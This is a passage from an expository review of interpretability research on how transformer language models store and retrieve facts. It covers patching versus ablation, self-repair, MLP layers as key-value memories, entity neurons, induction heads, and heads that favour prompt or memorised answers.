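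Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model stores facts across many layers. Their evidence is stronger for which layers are on the route than for which layers store the fact. They acknowledge that a layer on the route might extract part of the answer from its weights, but it might instead only prepare the name for another layer or convert what an earlier layer extracted into a usable form. Because they intervene on whole layers, they also can't separate the effects of attention from those of the MLP.

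The state at the end of a path isn't always enough to produce the answer. When all later layers received that state but the earlier ones were filled with the other person's states, Llama failed on 44.5% of the primary paths and Qwen on 56.05%. In these cases, later words seem to depend on the subject's states at earlier layers too. This is another reason not to treat one layer as the point where the model retrieves the fact.

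The alternative paths show that deeper layers can also retrieve the fact when the researcher routes the name through them. For about a third of the prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues could combine the start of one path with the end of the other. But the depth of the alternatives depends partly on the method. When they filled the skipped layers with an earlier state of the same subject instead of the other person's state, the average endpoint moved from 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. They also say it is unclear whether the models use these paths in normal runs. The paths might be leftovers from training. The greedy search probably misses some paths, so the percentages are a lower bound on the share of facts that have an alternative under this kind of intervention.

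Hochman and colleagues use these results to explain the mismatch with editing. If recall requires several transformations of the subject's state, an edit can succeed by changing any of them, wherever the fact is stored. The researchers don't report edits that test this explanation. It fits successful edits in early layers best. If GPT-J finishes the necessary transformations as early as Llama does, an edit at layer 25 can't be changing one of them. Such an edit seems more likely to override what earlier layers produced, as Hase and colleagues suggest.

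### When patching and ablation disagree

If a model has more than one way to reach an answer, patching and ablation can give opposite impressions of the same component. Suppose components A and B each add 4 points to the score for "Seattle", and the best wrong answer always has a score of 3:

| Experiment | From A | From B | Score for "Seattle" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 4 | 4 | 8 | Seattle |
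| Clean run, A ablated | 0 | 4 | 4 | Seattle |
| Clean run, B ablated | 4 | 0 | 4 | Seattle |
| Clean run, both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| Corrupted run, A patched in | 4 | 0 | 4 | Seattle |
| Corrupted run, B patched in | 0 | 4 | 4 | Seattle |

Patching either component restores the answer, so each is sufficient, but ablating either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so neither is necessary. A researcher who ran only the patching experiment would think A was decisive, while someone who ran only the ablation would think the model could do without it. Only ablating both shows that the model needs at least one of them. If the wrong answer had a score of 5 instead, neither patch alone would restore the answer, and ablating either component would break it.

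Recording scores as well as answers helps in this example, because each ablation costs 4 points. But the two methods can also disagree about the size of the effect. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network in which each component adds its contribution independently and the sign of the total score determines the answer. Let $c_i(x)$ be component $i$'s contribution to the score on prompt $x$. Patching its value from prompt A into prompt B changes B's score by

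$$c_i(A) - c_i(B),$$

whereas ablating it on prompt B changes the score by

$$-c_i(B).$$

Patching measures how much the component's contribution differs between the two prompts, and ablation measures how much it contributes to one of them, so either result can be large when the other is small.

Khemais's construction works with just two components. Each contributes 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, so the totals are 2 and −1, and their opposite signs give different answers. Patching one component's value from A into B changes B's total to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating one component on B leaves a total of −0.5 and the answer unchanged. Conversely, a component that contributes equally to both prompts has no effect under patching but may have a large one under ablation.

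The theorem is exact only for this simplified network. In a real transformer, ablating a head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, and Khemais derives a formula for the resulting error. In 39 ablation experiments on small transformers trained on an artificial task, the simplified model generally predicted the outcome worse when this interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

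### Self-repair

In these examples, the remaining component behaves the same way whether or not the other one is working, but in self-repair it changes its output to compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed self-repair during factual recall, using 1,209 prompts and a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was its direct effect, the amount its output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The second was the fall in that score after they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt the layers after it.

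Later layers were compensating for the ablated layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer was no longer raising it. These effects were strongest when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost score. So if a middle layer directly contributed 10 points, ablating it would lower the final score by only about 3.

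Earlier researchers suspected that networks develop backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still has backups, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components may be more likely to have backups. This matters for any claimed functional split, because a model can still perform a task after a component it normally uses is ablated.

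Later layers also counteract earlier ones in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

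Removing a layer in such a model can therefore also remove the correction that would have followed, which makes the measured loss smaller even if no backup takes over. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, the family Meng and colleagues used for their main results, so ablation scores from GPT-2 may be a poor guide to newer models.

### Patching weights instead of activations

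Activation patching has another limitation that isn't due to redundancy. A component may score highly because it collects and passes on a signal from earlier components. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) tries to separate the source of a capability from the components that relay it by moving weights between models.

Researchers start with a base model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions. They give both the same input, copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model, and leave the rest of the base model unchanged. They then measure how far an internal state moves towards a direction associated with following the instruction. If it moves a long way, the copied weights help to create the signal. A component that only relays the signal should have much less effect, because the base model's earlier layers don't supply it.

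Sun and colleagues combined weight patching with activation patching and found likely sources in shallow layers, heads in the middle layers that gather and route the signal, and later components that turn it into a response.

They haven't tested weight patching on facts, and it can only locate a difference between two models. If the pair were GPT-J before and after a ROME edit that replaced "Seattle" with "Paris", weight patching would identify the edited layer, because the weights differ nowhere else. That would show where the edit wrote "Paris", but not where the model had stored "Seattle". A more useful pair would be two models that learned different facts through ordinary training. Swapping their MLP or attention weights could then show which of these sets of weights transfers the facts.

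## Do MLP layers store facts while attention retrieves them?

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) expressed a popular idea about factual recall in the title *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, though they later renamed the paper *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* In its strongest form, the idea is that only the weights of MLP layers store the link between the Space Needle and Seattle. Attention heads only move information, by bringing the parts of the name together and later carrying the answer to the end of the prompt. If so, replacing a model's MLP layers and leaving attention alone could change what the model knows.

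Even in this form, the idea describes two stages of one task. Recall would need both stages, so this would not be a functional split between two memory systems. But trained knowledge would have a definite location in the network.

### The MLP layer as a lookup table

The idea that MLP layers act as memories goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They noticed that an MLP layer does almost the same arithmetic as a key-value memory, a network component designed for looking things up. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output is

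$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the state at one token and $f$ is the non-linear function. Each neuron $i$ is one memory. Its key $k_i$ comes from the first matrix and determines which states activate the neuron. Its value $v_i$ comes from the second matrix and is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. In attention, the model computes keys and values from the current text. Here they are fixed weights, so they can hold trained knowledge.

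For a small example, suppose the state has just two numbers, of which the first is high for the Space Needle and the second for the Colosseum. The function $f$ turns negative numbers into zero, and we write each value as the points it adds to the scores for "Seattle" and "Rome". The state at "Needle" is (0.9, −0.2):

| Neuron | Key | Match with the state | After $f$ | Value (Seattle, Rome) | Added to the scores |
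|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 | (3, 0) | (5.4, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | −0.4 | 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Total | | | | | (6.1, 0.7) |

Neuron 1 stores the fact, while neuron 3 responds to either landmark and supports both cities. If we changed neuron 1's value to (0, 3), the total would be (0.7, 6.1) and the answer would be "Rome". ROME relies on the same principle, but its key is a pattern across all the layer's neurons.

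The activations don't have to add up to one, so many memories can contribute at once. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value makes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern more likely. The pattern need not be a fact; for example, a key might respond to "on the other" and its value might make "hand" more likely.

Every MLP layer fits the formula, whatever the layer has learned, so the fit is not evidence that MLP layers store facts. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a similarly general result, that under a mild condition any MLP is mathematically identical to a memory of examples it has processed.

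Garcia and colleagues also argue that a design with one neuron per fact would use parameters less efficiently than real language models do. Their design spreads facts across neurons. With $W$ parameters, it stores a number of facts proportional to $W/\log W$, the best possible rate. In a proof of concept, they edited facts by replacing a transformer's whole MLP with one that stored the new facts. This method scored almost perfectly on changing the intended facts without side effects, while earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when changing a tenth of the facts.

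This is what we would expect if the strong claim were true, and it shows that a transformer can work this way, though not that ordinary training produces such a replaceable store. The MLP also had to tolerate imprecise input. When Garcia and colleagues inserted a trained MLP behind frozen attention, the MLP could already store every fact, but the combined model answered reliably only once the MLP favoured each correct answer by a clear margin.

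### Three steps at two positions

How could a lookup at "Needle" produce the right answer several words later? Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed three steps:

1. At "Needle", early MLP layers enrich the state with many attributes of the Space Needle, such as its city, its country and its type of building. They can't select the city, because "is in the city of" comes later in the text.
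2. Information about the relation, here "is in the city of", reaches the last position.
3. Attention heads at the last position read the enriched state at "Needle" and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

They supported this account by blocking attention edges, which means setting one position's attention weight on another to zero in a group of neighbouring layers. This cuts the direct route between the two positions in those layers but leaves the other routes open. If the answer gets worse, the model needed information that travels along that edge.

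Blocking the last position's access to the relation words caused damage in earlier layers than blocking its access to the subject. This order fits the account, because attention heads can select the city only after the last position has information about the relation. The steps also match the early and late sites in causal tracing.

But blocking shows only that some information has to travel from "Needle" to the last position. Like the main causal tracing experiment, it can't show whether the state at "Needle" already contains "Seattle" or only identifies the building.

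More recent evidence suggests that the attributes are already present at the last subject token. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained linear maps to predict an answer from the state at that token in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually 50–80% of the way through the network. A score of 1 would mean that the correct answer always ranked first, and 0.5 that it always ranked second.

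They repeated the test on three of the models, using Wikipedia facts that each model could recall. At the best layer, the top-ranked answer was correct 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. This supports enrichment, although a linear map can find information that the model doesn't use. The test also can't show whether MLP layers or attention heads put the information there.

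### Heads that look up attributes

The strong claim is that attention heads transfer facts without storing any. Geva and colleagues (2023) complicated this claim by reporting that the heads that extract an attribute often map subjects to attributes in their own weights.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined such heads in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They applied the unembedding matrix to each head's output to see how much the head added directly to each token's score. They also split each contribution according to the token it came from, and found four contributors to the answer:

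- Subject heads read mainly from the subject and extract attributes of a certain type, whatever the relation. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raises the score of "basketball".
- Relation heads read mainly from the relation words and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as many different countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers raise the scores of many answers that fit the relation.

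To test subject heads further, Chughtai and colleagues fixed a head's attention entirely on the last subject token and varied the subject. A head for sports produced the right sport for athletes and none for Stephen Hawking. The head's weights therefore select one type of attribute and turn it into the right output, rather than just copying whatever is there. But the test used states to which earlier layers had already added information about the subject, so it doesn't show whether the head's weights store the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball or only extract a sport from a state that already contains one.

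None of these contributors needs to find the answer alone. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Contributor | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Relation head | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed head | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The subject head supports Italy and Rome equally, and the relation head supports Italy and Spain equally, so their sum favours Italy. Removing either head leaves Italy ahead, but removing both the subject head and the mixed head leaves Italy tied with Spain. Additive recall is therefore partly redundant, like the alternative paths through the layers.

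It also exposes a weakness of logit difference, the measure Zhang and Nanda recommend. If we score only Italy against Spain, the relation head and the MLP layers appear to contribute nothing, because they raise both countries' logits equally. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of the earlier circuit for choosing between "John" and "Mary", which explains how the model picks the right name but not how it determines that a name should come next.

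These results come mostly from one model and a small set of handwritten prompts. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The balance between heads and MLP layers also varies with the architecture. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a 2025 comparison of recall across architectures, found that early MLP layers were most important for facts in GPT-type models, whereas attention was more important than MLP layers in Qwen-type models.

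### Swapping old and new weights

Researchers can run more direct tests on small models because they control everything the models learn. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) trained models on artificial text in which some predictions depended both on which tokens usually follow each other and on information in the prompt. MLP layers tended to learn the common pairs, while attention learned to use the prompt. They attribute this difference largely to noise in the training updates. They found similar differences when they ablated parts of Pythia models and tested them on simple reasoning tasks. However, a common word pair is much simpler knowledge than a fact about a named building.

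In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) tested memorisation with 100,000 random 100-bit sequences. The sequences have no grammar or meaning, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. For the weight swap, they used models with one layer of attention followed by an MLP. They trained each model on one set of sequences for 40,000 steps, then on a new set for another 40,000. By the end, each model had learned the new set and forgotten the old one.

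They then combined weights from the two stages, without further training, and tested recall of the first set:

| Attention weights | MLP weights | Recall of the first set |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | End of training | Forgotten |
| End of training | Before the switch | Above chance |
| Before the switch | End of training | Not reported |

Putting back the old MLP restores some recall of the first set of sequences, even though the attention weights have since been trained on other sequences. This is good evidence that the MLP holds information specific to the first set. It doesn't show that attention holds none, and testing that would require the reverse swap. The new attention weights also developed from the old ones, so they may still have suited the old MLP. A stricter test would use attention weights from a model never trained on the first set.

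In other experiments, a simple classifier could use the attention output to tell which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences the model was processing, with over 80% accuracy from early in training. The accuracy of a classifier using the MLP output stayed well below 50%. Many heads always read from the same few positions, so they gave the MLP similar information at every point in a sequence. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention learns a reusable way to identify sequences and the MLP stores what comes next in each. Models with their attention weights held at zero failed to learn the sequences at all, so the two functions are not independent.

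Attention can also learn to use a store that already exists. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) froze an MLP they had built to contain facts and trained only attention. The task resembled "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", where the model must infer the relation from the examples and look up the missing answer. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. Attention learned a similar pattern when the MLP had acquired its facts through training. This supports the idea that attention retrieves facts, but it doesn't test whether MLPs are where transformers store them, because Huang and colleagues decided in advance that the facts would be in the MLP.

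### Facts in the word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues show that a transformer can also store facts in the vectors that represent subjects, outside both the MLP layers and attention. Their models learn $N \times R$ facts, one for each pairing of $N$ subjects with $R$ relations. In one construction, each subject's vector contains all its answers in separate blocks. The vector for "Space Needle" might have one block for Seattle, one for the United States and one for 1962. The MLP only has to select the block that matches the relation.

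Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this works with vectors of length $6R\log N + 1$ and an MLP whose width is proportional to $R\log N$. They also prove that $R$ attention heads can do the selecting without an MLP if the vectors are slightly longer. In both versions, the facts are in the subject vectors. A third construction uses short vectors and a conventional MLP lookup table whose width is proportional to $N \times R$.

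For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, $N \times R$ is 65,536, whereas $R\log_2 N$ is 192. These figures leave out constant factors. The total number of parameters is similar even with the smaller MLP, because the table of subject vectors takes up the space the MLP saves.

Training produced a solution of this type. Models that could adjust their word vectors memorised all the facts with vectors of length 128. Models with random, frozen vectors needed a length of at least 512 to learn 16 relations. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze a trained model, invented new facts and rewrote only the subject vectors to encode them. The MLP answered many questions about the new facts without retraining, so it had learned a general way to select answers.

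This seems to contradict the weight swap, where the old MLP brought back old memories. The difference probably comes from the data, because in both cases training stored the information where the setup allowed. Nguyen and colleagues' sequences contain only zeros and ones, so no sequence has its own vector that could store its continuation, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues gave every subject its own vector.

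Language models are somewhere in between. Many names consist of several tokens and have no vector of their own, so the model would have to assemble the blocks in its middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that enrichment may do this. An MLP lookup could still supply the contents of the blocks.

One way to distinguish the two arrangements is by the models' mistakes. When the vectors were too short, models with trained vectors mostly gave another attribute of the right subject, like naming the Space Needle's country when asked for its city. At about 57% accuracy, such answers made up 84% of their errors, compared with 39% in models with frozen vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues have not yet tested this in large language models.

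Attention weights can store associations too. Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, prove that a single attention layer without an MLP can memorise training examples, and that it can memorise more of them with more heads. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) compares an attention-only model with one that has an MLP, at equal parameter counts, and reports that accuracy rose linearly with size only in the attention-only model. Both results concern what small or idealised networks can do, so they don't show where GPT or Qwen models keep their facts. They do rule out the argument that facts must be in MLP layers because attention can't hold them.

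### Neurons for individual entities

If MLP layers do hold facts, how specialised are their parts? Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons tied to people, places and other entities. They gave models phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised each activation against ordinary text, giving $z$, and scored each neuron by

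$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active no matter what the phrase asks about. The highest-scoring neuron for each entity became its candidate. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates for 200 popular entities were in the first six of 28 layers.

Yona and colleagues then multiplied a candidate neuron's activation by a negative number. For the Obama neuron, this reduced the score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump barely changed. For 131 of the 200 entities, the intervention harmed recall of the entity without disrupting the model.

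They also replaced names in questions with "X", gave X the average state of an entity and activated one entity's neuron. Among questions the model could answer with the real name, a correct answer appeared in the top five 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated the wrong entity's neuron. They chose the best activation strength for each entity, so the success rate may be too high.

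These are striking effects for single neurons, but reversing a neuron's sign does more than remove its contribution. It makes the neuron push the state away from Obama, so the damage doesn't show that the model would fail if the neuron were silent.

Some related entities also share a neuron: Japan with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues measured at the end of the name, so these neurons may respond partly to that word. But they can't depend only on spelling, because the Paris neuron was also the top candidate when the name was written in other scripts.

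The effects were much weaker in other model families:

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, neurons that also restored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Even in Qwen, the Obama neuron seems to identify Obama rather than store his birthplace or his wife's name. Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as access points to facts spread across other parts of the model. This may explain why Qwen has influential MLP neurons even though the 2025 comparison found attention more important in that model. MLP neurons could identify the subject and attention could then supply much of the attribute, which would nearly reverse the division in the original title of Dong and colleagues' paper.

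### Changes of role during training

The Obama neuron kept its role after Qwen2.5-7B was further trained to follow instructions. When Yona and colleagues repeated the search in that version, the top neuron had not changed for 190 of the 200 entities. Roles can change much more during pretraining.

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced which of OLMo-7B's 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers contributed to factual sentences at 40 training snapshots and in the finished model. They classed a component as general if it contributed throughout the sentence, and as more specialised if it contributed mainly to names, the answers for one relation or the answer for one fact.

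The number of heads with any role grew from 113 to 423. From one snapshot to the next, a general head had a 95% chance of keeping its role. A head specialised in one fact's answer had only a 48% chance of keeping its role and a 29% chance of dropping out altogether. Only about a fifth of the heads that had this specialised role in either the last snapshot or the finished model had it in both. The last snapshot came after 838 billion tokens of training and the finished model after about 2.7 trillion, so the heads had plenty of time to change.

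MLP layers looked steadier than attention heads, and most remained general. This might suggest that MLP layers store facts stably while the heads that retrieve them change, but Hakimi and colleagues warn that their method could produce the same contrast. They used a threshold of 0.9 for MLP layers and 0.1 for heads. They also treated each MLP layer as one unit, although it contains thousands of neurons. If half of those neurons changed from one fact to another, the layer could still count as general throughout.

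## Do different heads serve facts from training and facts from the prompt?

When a prompt falsely states that the Space Needle has moved to Oslo, the prompt supports the answer "Oslo" and the model's training supports "Seattle". Several research groups have looked for attention heads that support one answer or the other. They call the heads that support "Seattle" memory heads or parametric heads, and those that support "Oslo" in-context heads. The two sets are good candidates for a functional split if these names are accurate, which depends largely on how researchers measure what a head does.

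### Four ways to measure a head

Attention weights are the easiest to obtain, because the model already computes them, but they don't measure how much a head writes. The head writes $\alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ from token $j$, so if the vector $x_j W_V W_O$ is very short, it writes almost nothing from that token even when $\alpha_{ij}$ is large. The length of the full product $\alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ is therefore a second measurement.

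A third is the head's direct effect on an answer's score, which can be negative.

Here is a head at the last token of "The Space Needle has been moved to Oslo. The Space Needle is in the city of", with invented numbers:

| Token the head reads | Attention weight | Length of $x_j W_V W_O$ | Length of what the head writes | Direct effect on "Oslo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (first word) | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.0 |
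| Oslo | 0.25 | 8.0 | 2.00 | −1.5 |
| Needle | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 | +0.1 |

This head writes almost nothing from the word "The", and what it writes from "Oslo" makes the answer "Oslo" less likely. Judging by the weights alone, we would wrongly think that it mainly uses "The" and also helps to copy "Oslo".

Tokens like "The" in this example are attention sinks. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, often to the first token of the text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B and found that 60% of their attention went to sinks. At both layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the head off. This suggests that attention to a sink mostly serves to switch the head off.

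The direct effect also leaves out anything the head does by changing the input to later layers. Ablation, the fourth measurement, includes those indirect effects, but self-repair can make an important head look unimportant. The studies below use different combinations of these measurements, which explains some of their disagreements.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-understood heads that use information from the prompt. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and predicts that token. Given "light cat table water light cat", it raises the score of "table".

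Finding the earlier "cat" isn't enough, because the head needs the word after it. Elhage and colleagues showed how two heads in different layers can solve this together:

1. At "table", a previous-token head in an earlier layer reads "cat" and adds to the state at "table" the information that the preceding word was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head forms a query for a position whose preceding word was "cat". The key at "table" matches.
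3. The induction head copies "table" into the state at the second "cat", which makes "table" a likely next token.

In a variant, the first head works at the second "cat". It attends to the earlier "cat" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

In both versions, the induction head depends on another head that doesn't copy the answer, so a list of heads that copy from the prompt leaves out part of the route. The procedure doesn't require any knowledge about cats or tables, and researchers usually test it on sequences of random words.

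Heads in larger models take more of the preceding text into account. In Mistral-7B, Oskin compared the attention on a token with the head's average attention at the same distance. The attention was 1.7 times the average when one word before the token matched the current word, and 3.8 times the average when two words in a row matched.

### The comparison with human recall

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory (of particular events) from semantic memory (general knowledge). A transformer's use of the prompt may be analogous to episodic memory, and its trained knowledge to semantic memory. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with a model of how people recall word lists.

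In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then name them in any order. After naming one word, they tend to name another that was close to it in the list, and more often one that came later than one that came earlier. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains this with a mental context that changes gradually as each word arrives:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

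Here $t_i$ is the context after word $i$, $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is the context associated with the new word, and $\beta$ controls how much the new word changes the context. $\rho$ keeps the length of $t_i$ constant. Recalling "cat" brings back the context in which the person studied it, and since neighbouring words have similar contexts, this helps the person recall "table". If $\beta$ is 1, each word replaces the context completely, and the model can recall the list in strict order. If $\beta$ is about 0.7, the model recalls words out of order, much as people do.

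Ji-An and colleagues show that CMR's equations can be rewritten as a two-step induction circuit. Retrieving the old context of "cat" corresponds to the head that finds the earlier "cat", and using that context to retrieve "table" corresponds to the induction head. They also gave language models repeated sequences of random tokens, measured how each head's attention varied with distance from the earlier occurrence, and fitted CMR to the resulting curves. Across 12 models, the average squared error for the 20 strongest induction heads was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable parameters.

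Ji-An and colleagues tested whether these heads matter on ordinary text by ablating the 10% of heads that CMR described best. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which indicates how much it gains from a longer prompt. In most of the models, ablating these heads reduced the gain more than ablating the same number of random heads. The researchers note, however, that other heads may have compensated, and that the damage may come from some property of these heads other than their resemblance to human recall. Induction heads also aren't the only heads with this resemblance, since CMR fitted a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current word rather than to the word after it.

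Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) later found more of the order effects known from human memory. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, they trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch and repeated a random list of 500 tokens to them. Besides the preference for neighbouring words, they found heads that favoured the beginning of the list and heads that favoured the most recent tokens. The models' outputs tended to follow the order of the list, and this tendency disappeared when they ablated the induction heads.

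In the heads that Mistry and colleagues selected for this comparison, attention fell off gradually over the words after the match but not over the words before it, whereas people show a gradual decline in both directions. Models trained on larger web datasets often had more complicated attention curves.

The resemblance is good evidence that some heads retrieve prompt information by a rule similar to one that describes human recall, but much weaker evidence for a separate episodic memory system. Trained knowledge can't help with random sequences, so they isolate the use of prompt information but can't show whether the model also needs these heads to recall facts from training. The ablation on ordinary text didn't test factual recall separately. Also, a head can read every earlier token in the prompt directly, while people in a recall experiment can no longer see the list.

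### "The capital of Poland is London"

A conflict between the prompt and trained knowledge is a more direct test. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts of this form:

"The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"

Pairing 248 countries with false capitals produced about 63,000 prompts. Pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, gave the prompt's city in 26% of cases and the memorised capital in 43%. It was more likely to give the memorised capital if the country appeared often in the training data, and less likely to give the prompt's city if that city appeared often in the data.

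For each of the model's 384 heads, Yu and colleagues subtracted its direct effect on "London" from its direct effect on "Warsaw". Heads with a consistently large difference in favour of the memorised answer were candidate memory heads, and those with a large difference the other way were candidate in-context heads. They tested the candidates on 200 prompts by multiplying each head's value vectors by a number $\alpha$, then applied the best settings to the full set of prompts.

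The most effective change was to a single memory head, head 7 in layer 15. It raised the share of prompt-based answers to 88% according to the paper's abstract, or 86.2% in its results section, and reduced memorised answers to 4%. It also removed the influence of how often the names appeared in the training data. Increasing memorised answers was much harder, and amplifying the memory head raised them only from 43% to 50%. Amplifying the in-context head added about 12 percentage points to prompt-based answers.

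The paper describes the successful intervention as scaling the head down, but the multiplier was −0.7, so the head's output changed sign. If the head normally adds $c$ points to the lead of "Warsaw" over "London", ablating it would reduce the lead by $c$. Multiplying its output by −0.7 subtracts a further $0.7c$, so the lead falls by $1.7c$. As with the reversed Obama neuron in Qwen, the intervention doesn't show that the model needs the head to recall capitals.

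The head's role also seems narrow. Yu and colleagues examined its weights and found that many of the tokens it affected most were geographical. They then used the same head and multiplier on a wider range of facts, with prompts such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". Memorised and prompt-based answers both became less common, and the model gave more answers that were neither. A general switch between trained knowledge and prompt information should have worked here too. On capitals, a second memory head gave similar results, so the chosen head wasn't the only one that could change the answer even in that task.

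### Fetching a fact or suppressing a copy

"Memory head" suggests a head that fetches "Warsaw". But a head that only lowers the score of "London" would get the same result in the test that Yu and colleagues used to find memory heads. Here are two such heads, with invented scores:

| Head | Effect on "Warsaw" | Effect on "London" | Warsaw minus London | Difference after multiplying by −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
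| Fetches the stored fact | +2 | 0 | 2 | −1.4 |
| Suppresses the prompt's answer | 0 | −2 | 2 | −1.4 |

The difference in scores is 2 for both heads, and reversing either one favours "London" by the same amount. To distinguish the heads, we have to look at the two effects separately and check which token each head attends to.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, did this for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The second sentence repeats the start of the first, which suits induction heads well, and the model favoured the false answer in 96% of cases.

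Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 together accounted for about 70% of all the head contributions that favoured the true answer, "Apple", over the false one, "Google". Both attended mainly to "Google". On average, they lowered its score by 1.13 and 1.05 points respectively, more than any other head in the model. Their effect on the score of "Apple" was smaller than the average for their layers, so they favoured "Apple" almost entirely by making "Google" less likely.

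The heads that copied "Google" and the heads that opposed that answer both attended to the word "Google". A map of attention weights would therefore show strong attention to it from both groups, without showing which heads support the false answer.

Ortu and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the two suppressing heads affect how often the model gives the true answer. Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from about 30% to 50%.

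These heads can affect whether trained knowledge determines the answer without holding or retrieving any of it. The score for "Apple" has to come from elsewhere in the model. In GPT-2 small, part of it appears at the word "iPhone" as early as the first MLP layer. On average, that layer raised the true answer's score at the second mention of the subject from 0.9 to 1.93. We could remove the suppressing heads without damaging that information, and the model would still give fewer true answers because nothing would hold back the copying heads.

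### When the prompt tells the truth

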